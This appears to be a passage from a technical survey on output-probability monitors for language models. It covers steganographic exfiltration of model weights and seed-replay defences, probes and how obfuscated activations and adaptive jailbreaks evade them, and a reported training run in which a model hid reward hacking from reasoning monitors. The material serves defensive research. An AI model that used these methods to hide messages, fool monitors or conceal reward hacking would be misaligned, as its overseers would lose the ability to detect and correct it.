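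Inspectors can also use a sample of prompts to forecast how likely harm is on the worst prompt in a larger set. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found that the highest probabilities of harm often grow in a regular way as the number of prompts increases. In their model, each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies −ln p by the same factor, where p is the probability of harm that only the worst prompts reach. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and shrinking it by a third again gives a forecast of 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or about 0.2 per cent, for 10,000 prompts. The forecast for 100,000 is about 1.7 per cent.

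Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86 per cent of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. In a broader set of tests of the worst single query, 72 per cent were that close, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because the model can compute that in a single pass. The same information in a different word order therefore did not count. In a smaller test that counted any answer containing a key term, the forecasts remained fairly accurate.

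The forecasts assume that prompts in deployment come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the distributions differ, and they note that adversaries may adapt their queries to the model. An adversary looks for prompts that are worse than the trend predicts, so even a forecast that is accurate for ordinary traffic would not limit what they could find.

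The weights can change too. Fine-tuning produces a new model with a new distribution, and so does the kind of compression that weakened MULI. Unless an inspector repeats the reading after each change and confirms that the server runs the version that passed, a very small harmful mass may have been measured on a model other than the one in use.

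## Hidden messages in ordinary-looking text

Even an exact measurement of the harmful probability mass would miss harm that the judge can't detect. Steganography, which hides a message inside ordinary-looking text, produces such harm. The sender and receiver agree on a method beforehand, usually with a secret key, and everyone else sees an ordinary answer, such as gardening advice. The best-studied danger is that someone who has taken over a company's server could steal the model's weights by hiding them, a little at a time, in the answers it sends out.

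Distribution-level monitors have access to the probability of each word, so they could flag text that the model was unlikely to write. Whether this exposes a hidden message depends on how closely the text carrying it follows the model's own distribution.

### A measure of how well a message is hidden

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats detection as a statistical test of whether a text came from the ordinary distribution P or from the distribution Q of message-carrying text. Cachin measures the security of the hiding method by the relative entropy D, also called the KL divergence, between P and Q, taken here over whole texts rather than single tokens. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For example, suppose ordinary coin tosses come up heads half the time, and message-carrying tosses come up heads 52.2 per cent of the time. The relative entropy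 is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.522) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.478), or about 0.001 nats per toss. Ten tosses would be too few to tell the two apart, but ten thousand would give a good indication.

A standard result in statistics, the Chernoff–Stein lemma, makes this more precise. If a detector holds its false positive rate fixed and examines n independent tokens, its smallest possible chance of missing the message shrinks roughly as exp(−n × D). For a 1 per cent chance of a miss, n has to be about ln(100) / D:

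| Relative entropy per token (nats) | Tokens for a 1% chance of a miss |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 |
| 0.01 | 461 |
| 0.001 | 4,605 |
| 0.0001 | 46,052 |
| 0 | No number is enough |

These figures are optimistic, because the lemma describes the long run and ignores the extra data needed to keep false alarms low in a text of moderate length. With the biased coin, a detector that misses 1 per cent of messages after 4,600 tosses would flag about a quarter of ordinary sequences. Keeping both errors at 1 per cent takes about 11,000 tosses. Tokens in real text also depend on one another. The lemma still gives the right order of magnitude, and it shows that a sender who makes each token ten times less suspicious can write ten times as much.

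In the last row of the table, the relative entropy is zero, so P and Q give every text the same probability. Anything a detector computes from the text therefore has the same distribution whether or not the text carries a message. A test that flags 1 per cent of ordinary answers will also flag 1 per cent of message-carrying answers. Using the model's output distribution doesn't help, because message-carrying text fits it exactly as well as ordinary text does.

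Text can carry a hidden message and still follow the model's distribution perfectly, because the sampler chooses tokens at random anyway, and an outsider can't distinguish random choices from choices that depend on a secret. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) gives methods with zero relative entropy for any text source with finite memory. Rinberg and colleagues restate a theorem from 2002 that assumes only that basic cryptography works: for any detector that runs in a reasonable time, some hiding method exists that the detector catches hardly more often than it raises false alarms.

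### How much a message can carry

Even a perfect hiding method has limited room. If the model's next word is certain, the sender has no choice to make and can't convey anything. The measure of the room available is the entropy of the distribution, in bits:

H = −Σ pᵢ × log₂ pᵢ

For the earlier toy vocabulary, with probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, the entropy is 1.20 bits. It drops to 0.64 bits at a temperature of 0.5. For two tokens with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, it is 0.08 bits. Rinberg and colleagues prove that if the receiver can decode a hidden message without error, the message can't carry more information than the entropy of the text produced by the hiding method. When the message is perfectly hidden, that text has the same distribution as the model's own, so the model's entropy is the limit. The 2008 constructions approach this limit as the text gets longer, so no proof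 could establish a lower one.

An operator could therefore shrink the channel by lowering the temperature, but the answers would become more repetitive. With greedy decoding, the entropy is zero and any departure from the most likely token is visible. Most operators want to keep random sampling, so they need a way to check it.

### Watermarks as the benign counterpart

Companies can have a legitimate reason to hide a signal, called a watermark, in a model's text: it lets them recognise later that the model wrote it. Early proposals noticeably changed the model's output distribution. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2024) describes a watermark that the owner of a secret key can find, but without the key, telling watermarked text from ordinary text would take an infeasible amount of computation.

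This guarantee is slightly weaker than zero relative entropy, since a detector with unlimited computing time might succeed, but the difference hardly matters in practice. Christ and colleagues show that the watermark stays undetectable even when a user can send the model any prompts and choose each one after seeing the earlier answers. Like most of modern cryptography, their proof assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) gives a newer construction based on the difficulty of learning certain functions from noisy examples.

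Rinberg and colleagues place watermarks and steganography on one spectrum. A watermark carries about one bit, present or absent, and uses the rest of the text's entropy to survive edits. Even the highest-capacity watermarks carry about one bit per block of text, and each block needs roughly 128 bits of entropy. A steganographic message can use nearly all of the entropy to carry information, because the receiver gets the text unedited.

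Undetectable watermarks are a problem for any monitor meant to recognise tampering from the text and its probabilities alone, because a monitor that could do this in general would also detect the watermarks. A key can help, since it makes the otherwise invisible signal easy to detect. Keyed monitors and the main defence against a compromised server both rely on this difference between having the key and not having it.

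### A bent sampler or a changed model

Tampering can happen in two places. One is the sampler, which a compromised host can alter so that the choice of token depends on a hidden message. This leaves the output distribution unchanged, as bypassing the sampler does, so the reading of a monitor that checks the distribution doesn't change either.

Alternatively, someone can modify the model and so change the output distribution itself, which leaves the monitor without a trusted reference.

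The compromised host is the easier case to defend against because the defender can still run an untampered copy of the model.

### Replaying the random draw

Computers don't usually draw truly random numbers. They start from a number called the seed and compute a long sequence that looks random, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Rinberg and colleagues use this to check a server's work:

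1. A separate gateway records each prompt and answer, the version of the model and code, and the seed.
2. An isolated verification server picks some of these records at random, in a way the inference server can't predict.
3. It feeds the prompt and the answer into a trusted copy of the model, which gives the logits at every position in a single pass.
4. It regenerates the random numbers from the seed and works out which token the sampler should have chosen at each position.
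5. It scores how far the recorded token departs from that choice, and passes large discrepancies to the security team.

The third step makes the check practical. A model needs one pass per token to write an answer but only one pass in total to read a finished one, and the hardware typically processes tokens three to five times faster when reading.

In the earlier example, the seed gave a draw of 0.70, which fell in the range from 0.665 to 0.910 and produced "Sure". If the record shows that seed with the word "Sorry", something has gone wrong. Without the seed, "Sorry" would have been the least suspicious word the server could send, because it had the highest probability.

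The defence avoids the impossibility result by fixing the seed. Text with zero relative entropy matches the output distribution averaged over all seeds, but the verification server compares it with the distribution for one particular seed, which puts nearly all its probability on one token. In the toy example, fixing the seed cut the entropy available to the sender from 1.20 bits to almost zero.

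### Honest noise

Even two honest runs with the same seed can differ. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition slightly changes the result, and that order depends on the hardware and on how many other requests the server is handling. If the random draw lands very close to the border between two tokens, a tiny change in the probabilities is enough to change which one is chosen.

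Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) found in *DiFR* that over 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly when they replayed answers with the same seed. Where tokens could differ, they usually had only two or three candidates. Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with a fixed seed and mapped where the answers diverged. About 95 per cent of the points they reached had a single continuation. The figure was 99.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B on their own hardware, which means that much of the noise comes from conditions on a busy service.

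The score has to forgive this noise and little else. For a sampler that lays the probabilities end to end, it is the chance that a slightly disturbed draw would have landed on the recorded token:

score(t) = Φ((b − u) / σ) − Φ((a − u) / σ)

Here u is the draw that the seed produces, a and b are the ends of the token's range, σ is the assumed size of the noise, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With u = 0.70 and an exaggerated σ of 0.02, "Sure" scores 0.96 and "Sorry" 0.04, while "Here", whose range begins at 0.910, scores practically zero. An operator who sets the threshold at 0.01 would accept "Sure" or "Sorry" and flag "Here". The experiments used a different sampler, which adds seeded noise to each logit and picks the token with the highest total, but the principle is the same.

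### What the bound of half a per cent means

Rinberg and colleagues count the tokens that the check would accept at each position and assume the worst case, rather than guessing how an attacker would encode a message. A position with k acceptable tokens can carry at most log₂ k bits, so a position with only one carries no information. They label a token that fails the score "suspicious" if it was among the model's most likely choices and "dangerous" if it wasn't. With a cut-off at about the eight most likely tokens, each suspicious token can carry at most 3 bits.

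On Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, hidden messages could use less than 0.5 per cent of the channel's full capacity in the worst case. A free choice among 150,000 tokens carries about 17 bits, so 0.5 per cent is about 0.086 bits per token, or 43 bits in a 500-token answer. Stealing the weights would take over 200 times as long as it would at full capacity. For a one-terabyte model on a service that outputs 1,000 gigabytes of text a day, the time would rise from about one day to more than 200.

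The factor of 200 is generous because it compares the defended server with one that can send any token at all, which would produce gibberish that a simple filter could catch. An attacker who already has to write plausible text is limited to the entropy of that text. If the entropy were 1 bit per token, the check would reduce the leak from 1 bit per token to at most 0.086, a slowdown of about 12 times. Rinberg and colleagues expect real leaks to be much smaller than this bound, however.

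They also prove a tighter bound for when the receiver doesn't know the seed and the server can't search through many possible answers for a convenient one. If 2 per cent of positions have two acceptable tokens, the limit is close to 0.02 bits per token. They call this a simplified picture because an attacker might find prompts with more of these positions.

### Two versions of the false positive rate

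The paper gives the false positive rate per token in two ways. The abstract has "< 10⁻²", or less than 1 per cent, while the list of contributions has "10⁻² %", or 0.01 per cent. The two are consistent, but an operator would care a great deal which is closer to the actual rate. If errors were independent, a harmless answer of 500 tokens would trigger at least one false alarm 99 per cent of the time at a rate of 1 per cent, and 5 per cent of the time at a rate of 0.01 per cent.

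The lower figure is probably correct. The paper's plots show the rate in per cent, so the abstract may have left out the per cent sign. A later experiment also fits the lower figure. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, applied the same rule to harmless answers from a small Llama model, drawing many random streams of 250 answers from one set of 250. The rule raised an alarm in 98.4 per cent of the streams, about the rate expected if four of the original answers contained a false alarm, or roughly one false alarm in 13,000 tokens (0.008 per cent). At 1 per cent per token, the set would have contained around 500 false alarms, and the rule would have raised an alarm in every stream.

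At a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent, a service that writes a billion tokens a day and checks all of them would get 100,000 false alarms a day. Operators can check a sample instead. If 1 per cent of answers carry a message, about 460 randomly chosen answers give a 99 per cent chance of including at least one, and 12,460 give the same chance of including at least 100. The larger sample matters because a single answer rarely contains enough evidence. Rinberg and colleagues leave open how to combine the evidence from many answers.

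### Follow-ups in 2026

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues studied how to combine evidence. They found that the obvious rule, raising the alarm at the first dangerous token, flagged nearly every harmless stream. It also missed every attack by a server that didn't know the seed. Those attacks used tokens to which the model assigned high probability, so the rule marked them as suspicious rather than dangerous. The comparison is a little unfair to the original work, which never proposed this rule.

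Counting answers with any mismatch doesn't work either, because between 41 and 87 per cent of harmless answers contain at least one, depending on the model. A mismatch is more informative if the seed strongly favoured one token, since rounding should rarely overturn a wide lead. The new monitor keeps a running score that starts at 1 and multiplies it after each answer by

1 + λ × (A − q)

where A is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch with a wide enough lead, and 0 otherwise. The rate q is a cautious estimate of how often harmless answers contain one, and λ sets how strongly the score reacts. The monitor chooses λ before it sees the answer.

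Suppose q is 0.05 and λ is 10. An answer with such a mismatch multiplies the score by 10.5, and an answer without one halves it. On honest traffic the average multiplier is 0.05 × 10.5 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. If a compromised server raises the mismatch rate to 30 per cent, the score typically passes 200 after about 24 answers.

The monitor raises the alarm when the score reaches 200. A score that doesn't grow on average has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching that level. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another 0.5 per cent for errors in estimating q, so the chance of any false alarm over the monitor's lifetime is at most 1 per cent. The actual monitor averages seven such scores, each with a different definition of a wide lead.

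On four models, the monitor caught a server that didn't know the seed in all 1,000 streams, after a median of 6 to 14 answers, and it never raised a false alarm. When the server knew the seed, the monitor always caught leaks of 0.026 bits per token on Qwen3-32B, but on other models it missed some leaks of a few hundredths of a bit per token throughout all 250 answers. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking a terabyte would take hundreds of trillions of tokens, while leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take about 8,500. The defence is therefore much better at preventing large leaks than small ones, such as an encryption key or a short harmful message.

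The guarantee about false alarms holds only while the prompts, model and hardware stay similar to those used to calibrate the monitor. If users change their habits, the service would have to recalibrate the monitor at a time when it knows the server isn't sending hidden messages.

Kezins (2026), in *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification*, measured the slowdown again on six models. With ordinary prompts, it ranged from 146 to 254 times and exceeded 200 on four models. With prompts chosen to make the model less certain, it fell to between 60 and 118 times. The lower range is better for planning because Rinberg and colleagues already assume the attacker can choose the prompts. Kezins recommends a threshold that adjusts to the model's uncertainty at each position.

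The same idea may be useful between rival companies or states. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a 2026 workshop paper, proposes it for checking agreements about what computers may be used for. One side has to show that randomly selected outputs are what a permitted computation would have produced. The better the permitted computation predicts the outputs, the less information they can carry about the results of a forbidden one. Kezins points out that uncertain outputs would weaken this scheme too.

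### What the replay takes for granted

The defence moves trust from the inference server to other parts of the system. The verification server must be uncompromised, the records must be complete, and the attacker must not be able to predict which answers will be checked. The attacker must also have no influence over the seeds, because an inference server that could pick its own seeds could send information through that choice while every token still passed verification.

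Other checks guarantee less or require more computation. Some services could publish a short fingerprint of the model's activations with each answer. This shows that the text is consistent with the model, but a host could write any text, run it through the model and publish a valid fingerprint. Cryptographic proofs require much less trust but far more computation. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), running Llama-2-70B once and proving part of the computation took about 13.9 hours, although checking the proof took only 46 seconds.

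Rinberg and colleagues state one limit in a footnote. The scheme doesn't protect against a model that reveals its weights as intended behaviour. The verification server runs the same model with the same seed, so it produces the same leak and finds nothing wrong. For changed weights, the result therefore depends on when the change happened:

| What someone changed | Replay with the approved weights |
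|---|---|
| The sampler | Finds tokens that the seed does not explain |
| The weights, after approval | Finds mismatches, because the approved model would have written something else |
| The weights, before approval | Finds nothing, because the approved model is the changed one |

The second row has good experimental support. Karvonen and colleagues used 300 tokens to detect, with an AUC above 0.999, whether a host had secretly replaced a model with a version compressed to 4 bits per weight. Compression changes a model much less than most retraining does.

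### Judging a message by its effects

The third row needs a method that doesn't depend on a reference. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) explain why the classical approach fails when the suspect text is a model's own reasoning. A detector needs examples of reasoning without hidden messages, but finding those examples is the problem it is supposed to solve. Another model's reasoning is a poor substitute because normal reasoning differs a lot from model to model.

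They propose to look at what the text enables someone to do. A hidden message is useful to a receiver who can decode it and useless to anyone else. So an auditor gives the text to the suspected receiver and to a "sentinel", a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code, and compares how much it helps each of them with a task:

gap = (receiver's gain from the text) − (sentinel's gain from the text)

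Suppose the receiver and the sentinel each solve 50 per cent of a set of problems without the text. With it, the receiver solves 80 per cent and the sentinel 60 per cent. Their gains are 30 and 10 percentage points, a gap of 20, so two thirds of the text's usefulness is hidden from the sentinel. In controlled experiments, the gap varied systematically with the strength of the encoding and the ability of the monitor.

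The test can work even if the text has zero relative entropy, because it doesn't depend on whether the text looks normal. But the auditor needs access to the receiver. That is possible when a model writes notes for itself or for another model in the same company, but not when the receiver is a stranger collecting answers over the internet. The auditor also has to choose a task on which the hidden information helps, or the test will show no gap. There will also be no gap if the receiver ignores the message during testing.

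## What internal probes and written reasoning show about monitors under pressure

Few researchers have tested output-probability monitors against an opponent who knows how they work. There is more evidence on two related kinds of monitor: probes, which read a model's activations, and monitors that read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. How far this evidence applies to output probabilities depends on how they are connected to activations and written reasoning.

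### From the last activation to the logits

A model processes text in layers. At each token, every layer takes a list of several thousand numbers and passes on an updated list. The first-token logits come from the list that the last layer produces at the end of the prompt. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, give the calculation that leads from this activation to the refusal-token probability, which in simplified notation is

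R(x) = Σ softmax(W · norm(h))ₜ, over all refusal tokens t

Here h is the activation, norm rescales it to a standard size, and W is a fixed table with one row per token in the vocabulary. Multiplying a token's row by the rescaled activation gives that token's logit.

None of these steps adds information. A monitor with access to h can do the multiplication itself, so the best possible monitor of the activation is at least as accurate as the best possible monitor of the logits.

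The last step, which turns the final activation into logits, may lose very little information. If the activation has 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the logits are 50,000 weighted sums of 4,096 unknowns, which is normally more than enough to solve for all of them. More is lost before this step, because the final activation omits much of what the model computed in earlier layers and at earlier tokens, and after it, because using only the refusal-token probability reduces the whole distribution to one number.

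### Why a richer channel can be easier to game

How hard a monitor is to game depends on how far an opponent can lower its score without reducing the harm. A probe has more information than a monitor of output probabilities, but that guarantees an advantage only for the best possible monitor on a fixed set of prompts. A probe may therefore not be harder to game.

Suppose an activation consists of three numbers, a, b and c, and the logits of "Sorry", "Sure" and "Here" are a + b, a and b. If a is 2 and b is 1, the logits are 3, 2 and 1 whatever the value of c. A probe that reads c can therefore detect something that doesn't affect the logits. However, training could also change c without changing any output probability, so the probe's reading could improve while the model behaved as before. This cannot happen to a monitor that reads the output distribution, because its reading changes only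 if the distribution does.

For a user, who controls only the prompt, output probabilities can instead be easier to manipulate than the activations a probe reads. In most language models, the activations at a token depend only on the text up to that token, so words added at the end of a request cannot change the activations at earlier tokens. They can still change the first-token probabilities, because the model computes those after reading the whole prompt.

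An obfuscated activation gets a low score from a monitor even though the concept the monitor is meant to detect is present. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) deliberately induced such activations, used them to fool a wide range of monitors, and concluded that they are widespread. For a monitor that reads output probabilities, the closest equivalent is a prompt that gets a low alarm score even though the model gives harmful outputs a large share of the probability. The result is a reason for caution about any monitor tested only for accuracy on ordinary data. It does not show that output probabilities are equally easy to game, because an opponent has less freedom to change them without changing the output.

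A low score can also mean that the model did not register the concept. Karne measured how strongly Gemma's activations indicated harm, in standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. Across the three levels of explicitness, the requests that Gemma refused averaged between 3.1 and 4.9, and those it answered averaged between 1.2 and 1.5. For the 344 requests that Gemma refused when they were blunt but answered when they were softer, scores fell by an average of 3.8 standard deviations. If Gemma registered less harm in the softer versions, even a perfect probe would find little. If it registered the harm in a form that this measurement misses, a better probe might detect it. A low refusal-token probability is ambiguous in the same way.

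### Probes that copy the refusal

Mishra and colleagues tested refusal-token probability alongside activation monitors on 15 open-weight models, using 38 ways of reading the activations. The test set had 1,712 harmful requests, reworded with slang, persuasive arguments or jailbreak templates, and 536 harmless ones, some of which contained violent-sounding words or a jailbreak template. The typical model refused 32.1 per cent of the harmful requests and 4.5 per cent of the harmless ones.

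For each model, they set every monitor's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless requests as the model had refused:

| Method | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 32.1% |
| Refusal-token probability | 31.4% |
| Latent Guard, at the end of the request | 23% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 43.9% |
| Linear probe, at the end of the request | 31.5% |
| Classifier based on word frequencies | 23.9% |
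| Llama Guard 3 | 39.5% |

Latent Guard, a published method, compares a prompt's activations with the average activations for known harmful and harmless prompts. Using activations from just before the reply, it caught more harmful prompts than the model's own refusals did. Refusal-token probability did no better than waiting to see whether the model refused.

Mishra and colleagues argue that Latent Guard succeeds at this position by detecting the model's own decision. To test this, they compared pairs of models on requests that one refused and the other answered. Let π_AB be the probability that model A's score is higher for a request that A refused than for one that A answered. Their statistic is

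Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1

A score that depends only on the request would give Π = 0, because any gain with one model would be lost with the other. If each model's score follows its own refusals, Π is positive. For example, π_AB = 0.8 and π_BA = 0.6 give Π = 0.4. On the reworded requests, Latent Guard had a Π of 0.42 just before the reply, close to the 0.49 for refusal-token probability. The monitors that read the end of the request all had a Π between 0.05 and 0.15. Every activation monitor that clearly beat the model's refusals had a Π of at least 0.25. Llama Guard 3 also beat the refusals, but its Π is 0 because it is a separate classifier whose score does not depend on the model under test.

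A copy of the model's decision to refuse can catch more than the decision itself because it also detects near-refusals. Part of the gain also arises because Mishra and colleagues counted refusals by searching replies for set phrases. An audit of 135 replies that this search had counted as answers to harmful requests found that only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or softened answers, or refusals that used different wording.

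Among the harmful requests counted as answered, the monitors that read just before the reply flagged 15 to 20 per cent, and refusal-token probability flagged about 6 per cent. These are poor results for monitors whose main purpose is to catch harmful requests the model would answer. The exact ranking is less certain, because each model's threshold was based on only about 24 harmless requests. Nobody had optimised the requests against these monitors, so the figures show the effect of ordinary rewording, not how the monitors would perform against an informed attacker.

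### Refusal signals earlier in the prompt

If the model's decision at the end of the prompt is unreliable, an earlier signal may be better. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for one using pairs of questions that differed in one word, such as "bomb" and "cake". They copied activations from the harmful question into the harmless one, a few layers at a time, and checked whether the model then refused to answer the question about cake.

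Across 40 such pairs, the strongest effect came from the tokens just after the harmful word, in the middle layers. The effect faded over the following tokens and partly recovered at the last one. The researchers concluded that some attacks suppress the refusal at the end of the prompt but leave its earlier traces intact.

They then built a detector, SALO, that scans activations across several layers and all tokens of the prompt. They trained it on about 5,500 prompts after removing known jailbreaks. The table compares it with an ordinary linear probe on GCG, a program that adds an optimised string of characters to a request, and on AutoDAN:

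| Model | GCG, linear probe | GCG, SALO | AutoDAN, linear probe | AutoDAN, SALO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.9% | 88.3% | 99.2% | 98.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 71.0% | 96.5% | 32.0% | 98.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.2% | 85.4% | 98.8% | 100.0% |

The signal seems concentrated in a few places. SALO uses the strongest response anywhere in the prompt, and when the researchers replaced this with the average response, detection of AutoDAN on Llama fell from 100 per cent to zero.

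These detection rates come with a false positive rate of 10 per cent on XSTest, which includes many harmless prompts that look harmful. Hu, Wang and colleagues expect a negligible false positive rate on ordinary traffic, but all the detection rates they report use this one threshold. Their explanation is also stronger for GCG than for AutoDAN. GCG adds a string at the end of a request, which cannot change the activations before it, whereas AutoDAN can change the text before the harmful words. SALO succeeded against AutoDAN in their experiments, but the order of the tokens does not guarantee that it will.

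The experiment gives a reason to distrust any monitor that reads only the end of the prompt, including one based on first-token probabilities. The remedy of reading earlier tokens is harder to apply to output probabilities, because the logits at those tokens predict the next word of the user's request. "Sorry" is presumably very unlikely there, even if the activations already point towards a refusal.

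### Detectors against an informed opponent

Hu, Wang and colleagues also tested SALO against prompts they had optimised to lower its score. SALO still flagged 84.3 per cent of them, and the share of attacks that produced harmful content fell to 7 per cent. Prompts that evaded SALO tended to lose their original meaning. In one case, a request about manipulating markets became a nonsensical question about a programming tool.

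One paper concludes that an attacker cannot suppress the signal without erasing the harmful meaning. That conclusion may be too strong, because the attacker in its tests gave more weight to evading the detector than to getting a harmful answer. An attacker with different priorities might evade the detector less often but get a harmful answer more often when it did.

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, September 2026) reports an even better result for a simpler detector, a linear probe for Falcon-Mamba-7B. This model carries information from token to token in a running internal state, whereas most language models look back over the earlier tokens directly. When the probe fires, the system strengthens the model's internal refusal signal for the whole answer. The probe fired on all 100 prompts adapted to the defence, and the attack succeeded 1 per cent of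 the time, compared with 15 per cent without the defence. Zero misses in 100 prompts is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 3 per cent.

The same adaptive attack weakened the detector on a transformer, the more common type of model. In another test, apparently also on a transformer, optimising the attack against the complete defence raised its success rate from 3.7 to 15.3 per cent. The probe was the weak point, since an attack failed against a version that strengthened refusal on every prompt. Bosco and Srinivasan say an operator could also replace the strengthening with a fixed refusal message without losing protection.

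Some probes failed even when no attacker had adapted to them. On RWKV-6, a model with a third type of architecture, one published jailbreak template reduced the probe's detection rate from 100 per cent to zero. On several models, probes trained only on plain prompts flagged every harmless prompt inside a jailbreak template, because they had learned to recognise the template. Training on harmless prompts in templates fixed this in all but one case.

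These results are only an analogy for monitors that read output probabilities. But they show that the same kind of detector can catch everything on one model and nothing on another, so a good result in an adaptive evaluation on one model is little evidence that the detector will work on the next. The only full adaptive evaluation of a first-token detector, Free Jailbreak Detection, covered a single model.

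Anthropic's researchers were cautious about this kind of evidence in 2025. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) sought to detect prompts asking for information about biological weapons without running a large separate classifier. They trained low-compute detectors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts and tested them on about 6,500 harmful ones, including 2,500 that had drawn harmful answers from a model in earlier tests. Their best probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2 per cent of the size of the main model. Retraining a copy of the model's last layer worked better, matching a classifier a quarter of the model's size.

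The people who wrote the 2,500 attacks were targeting other models and did not know about these detectors. Cunningham and colleagues warn that probes might do worse than separate classifiers under direct attack, partly because probes are built into the target model. A prompt that disturbs the model's computation may also disturb the probe's reading.

This caveat applies directly to monitors that read output probabilities, because those probabilities depend on every layer of the attacked model. The detector with the retrained last layer gives its verdict as a next token, "harmful" or "not", so its score is also an output probability. But that probability comes from a branch that doesn't write to the user and shares only the earlier layers with the model that does.

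Cunningham and colleagues also used the low-compute detectors as a first stage that passes suspicious prompts to a classifier that needs more compute. This reduced the total compute more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. But if an attacker's prompts reliably get past the first stage, the second stage never checks them. An operator who sends only the prompts with a high refusal-token probability to a better classifier takes the same risk.

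### When training penalises the evidence

Training can also damage a monitor, and the clearest recent example concerns written reasoning. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

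*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small run that was not part of any production model. During the run, terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26 per cent more frequent in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

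Suppose the 26 per cent rise in those features reflects an equal rise in the number of hacks. For every 1,000 hacks at the start, there would be 1,260 at the end:

| | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 | −10% |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 | +310% |
| All hacks | 1,000 | 1,260 | +26% |

A monitor that counted the hacks mentioned in the reasoning would have shown a 10 per cent improvement while the problem grew by a quarter. One that counted hacking-related words would have shown a much larger one. Talk of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run after the thoughts had been hidden, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

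Part of this result applies directly to output probabilities, because a model samples its reasoning from them. If it writes certain words 61 per cent less often, it is giving them less probability on average. A monitor like Aranguri's, which reads the probability of a chosen sentence in the reasoning, would probably have lost some of its signal here. It might still have done better than one that reads only text, because a sentence whose probability drops from one in ten to one in a thousand rarely appears in the text, but its probability is still easy to measure. Google's figures cover only what the model wrote, so they do not show whether this happened.

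The incident is only an analogy for refusal-token probability, because Google's run neither penalised nor rewarded refusals. Shallow alignment, however, shows a similar effect of training on the opening words of a response.

In *CoT Monitoring* (2025), OpenAI's researchers had already advised against strong optimisation pressure on written reasoning. Because it is difficult to tell when a model's reasoning has become misleading, they suggested that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax", giving up some possible improvements to keep the reasoning useful for detecting misbehaviour.

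Later work tries to make reasoning easier to monitor through training. In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models tasks with and without an added influence, such as a suggested answer or pressure to deceive. They trained the models to describe the role of the influence in their reasoning, using three methods: imitation of screened examples, rewards from language-model judges, and guidance on the model's own responses from a copy of the model with extra instructions.

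The benefit is hard to measure because a model might have given the same answer without the influence. Suppose it gives the suggested answer 80 per cent of the time with the suggestion and 20 per cent without it. The suggestion then caused at least (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.8, or 75 per cent, of the suggested answers. If it caused exactly 75 per cent, and a monitor detects the suggestion's role in 60 per cent of the suggested answers, the monitor finds between 47 and 80 per cent of those the suggestion caused. The upper figure, 0.60 / 0.75, assumes that every detection concerns an answer the suggestion caused. The lower figure, (0.60 − 0.25) / 0.75, assumes that the detections include all of the other 25 per cent.

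All three methods generally improved scores based on both the upper and lower limits, though not on every task. For Qwen3.5-4B on logic problems with a suggested answer, one method raised the upper-limit score by 12.45 points but lowered the lower-limit score by 6.22, so the true detection rate could have risen or fallen.

Fu and colleagues did not train output probabilities to be informative, so their success is only an encouraging analogy. Their measurement problem applies more directly, because a developer who trained a model to make its refusal-token probability more informative would also need separate evidence of what that probability indicates.

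*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, a December 2026 post from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, based on the institute's pre-release tests of models. This may increase the need for monitors that do not depend on written reasoning, but it does not show that output probabilities would remain reliable for longer under the same pressure.

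### Whether a model can set its own probabilities

So far, the pressure on the monitor has come from a user or from training. A capable model could in principle also adjust its own probabilities, because it is prompted to or because it has figured out how the monitor works.

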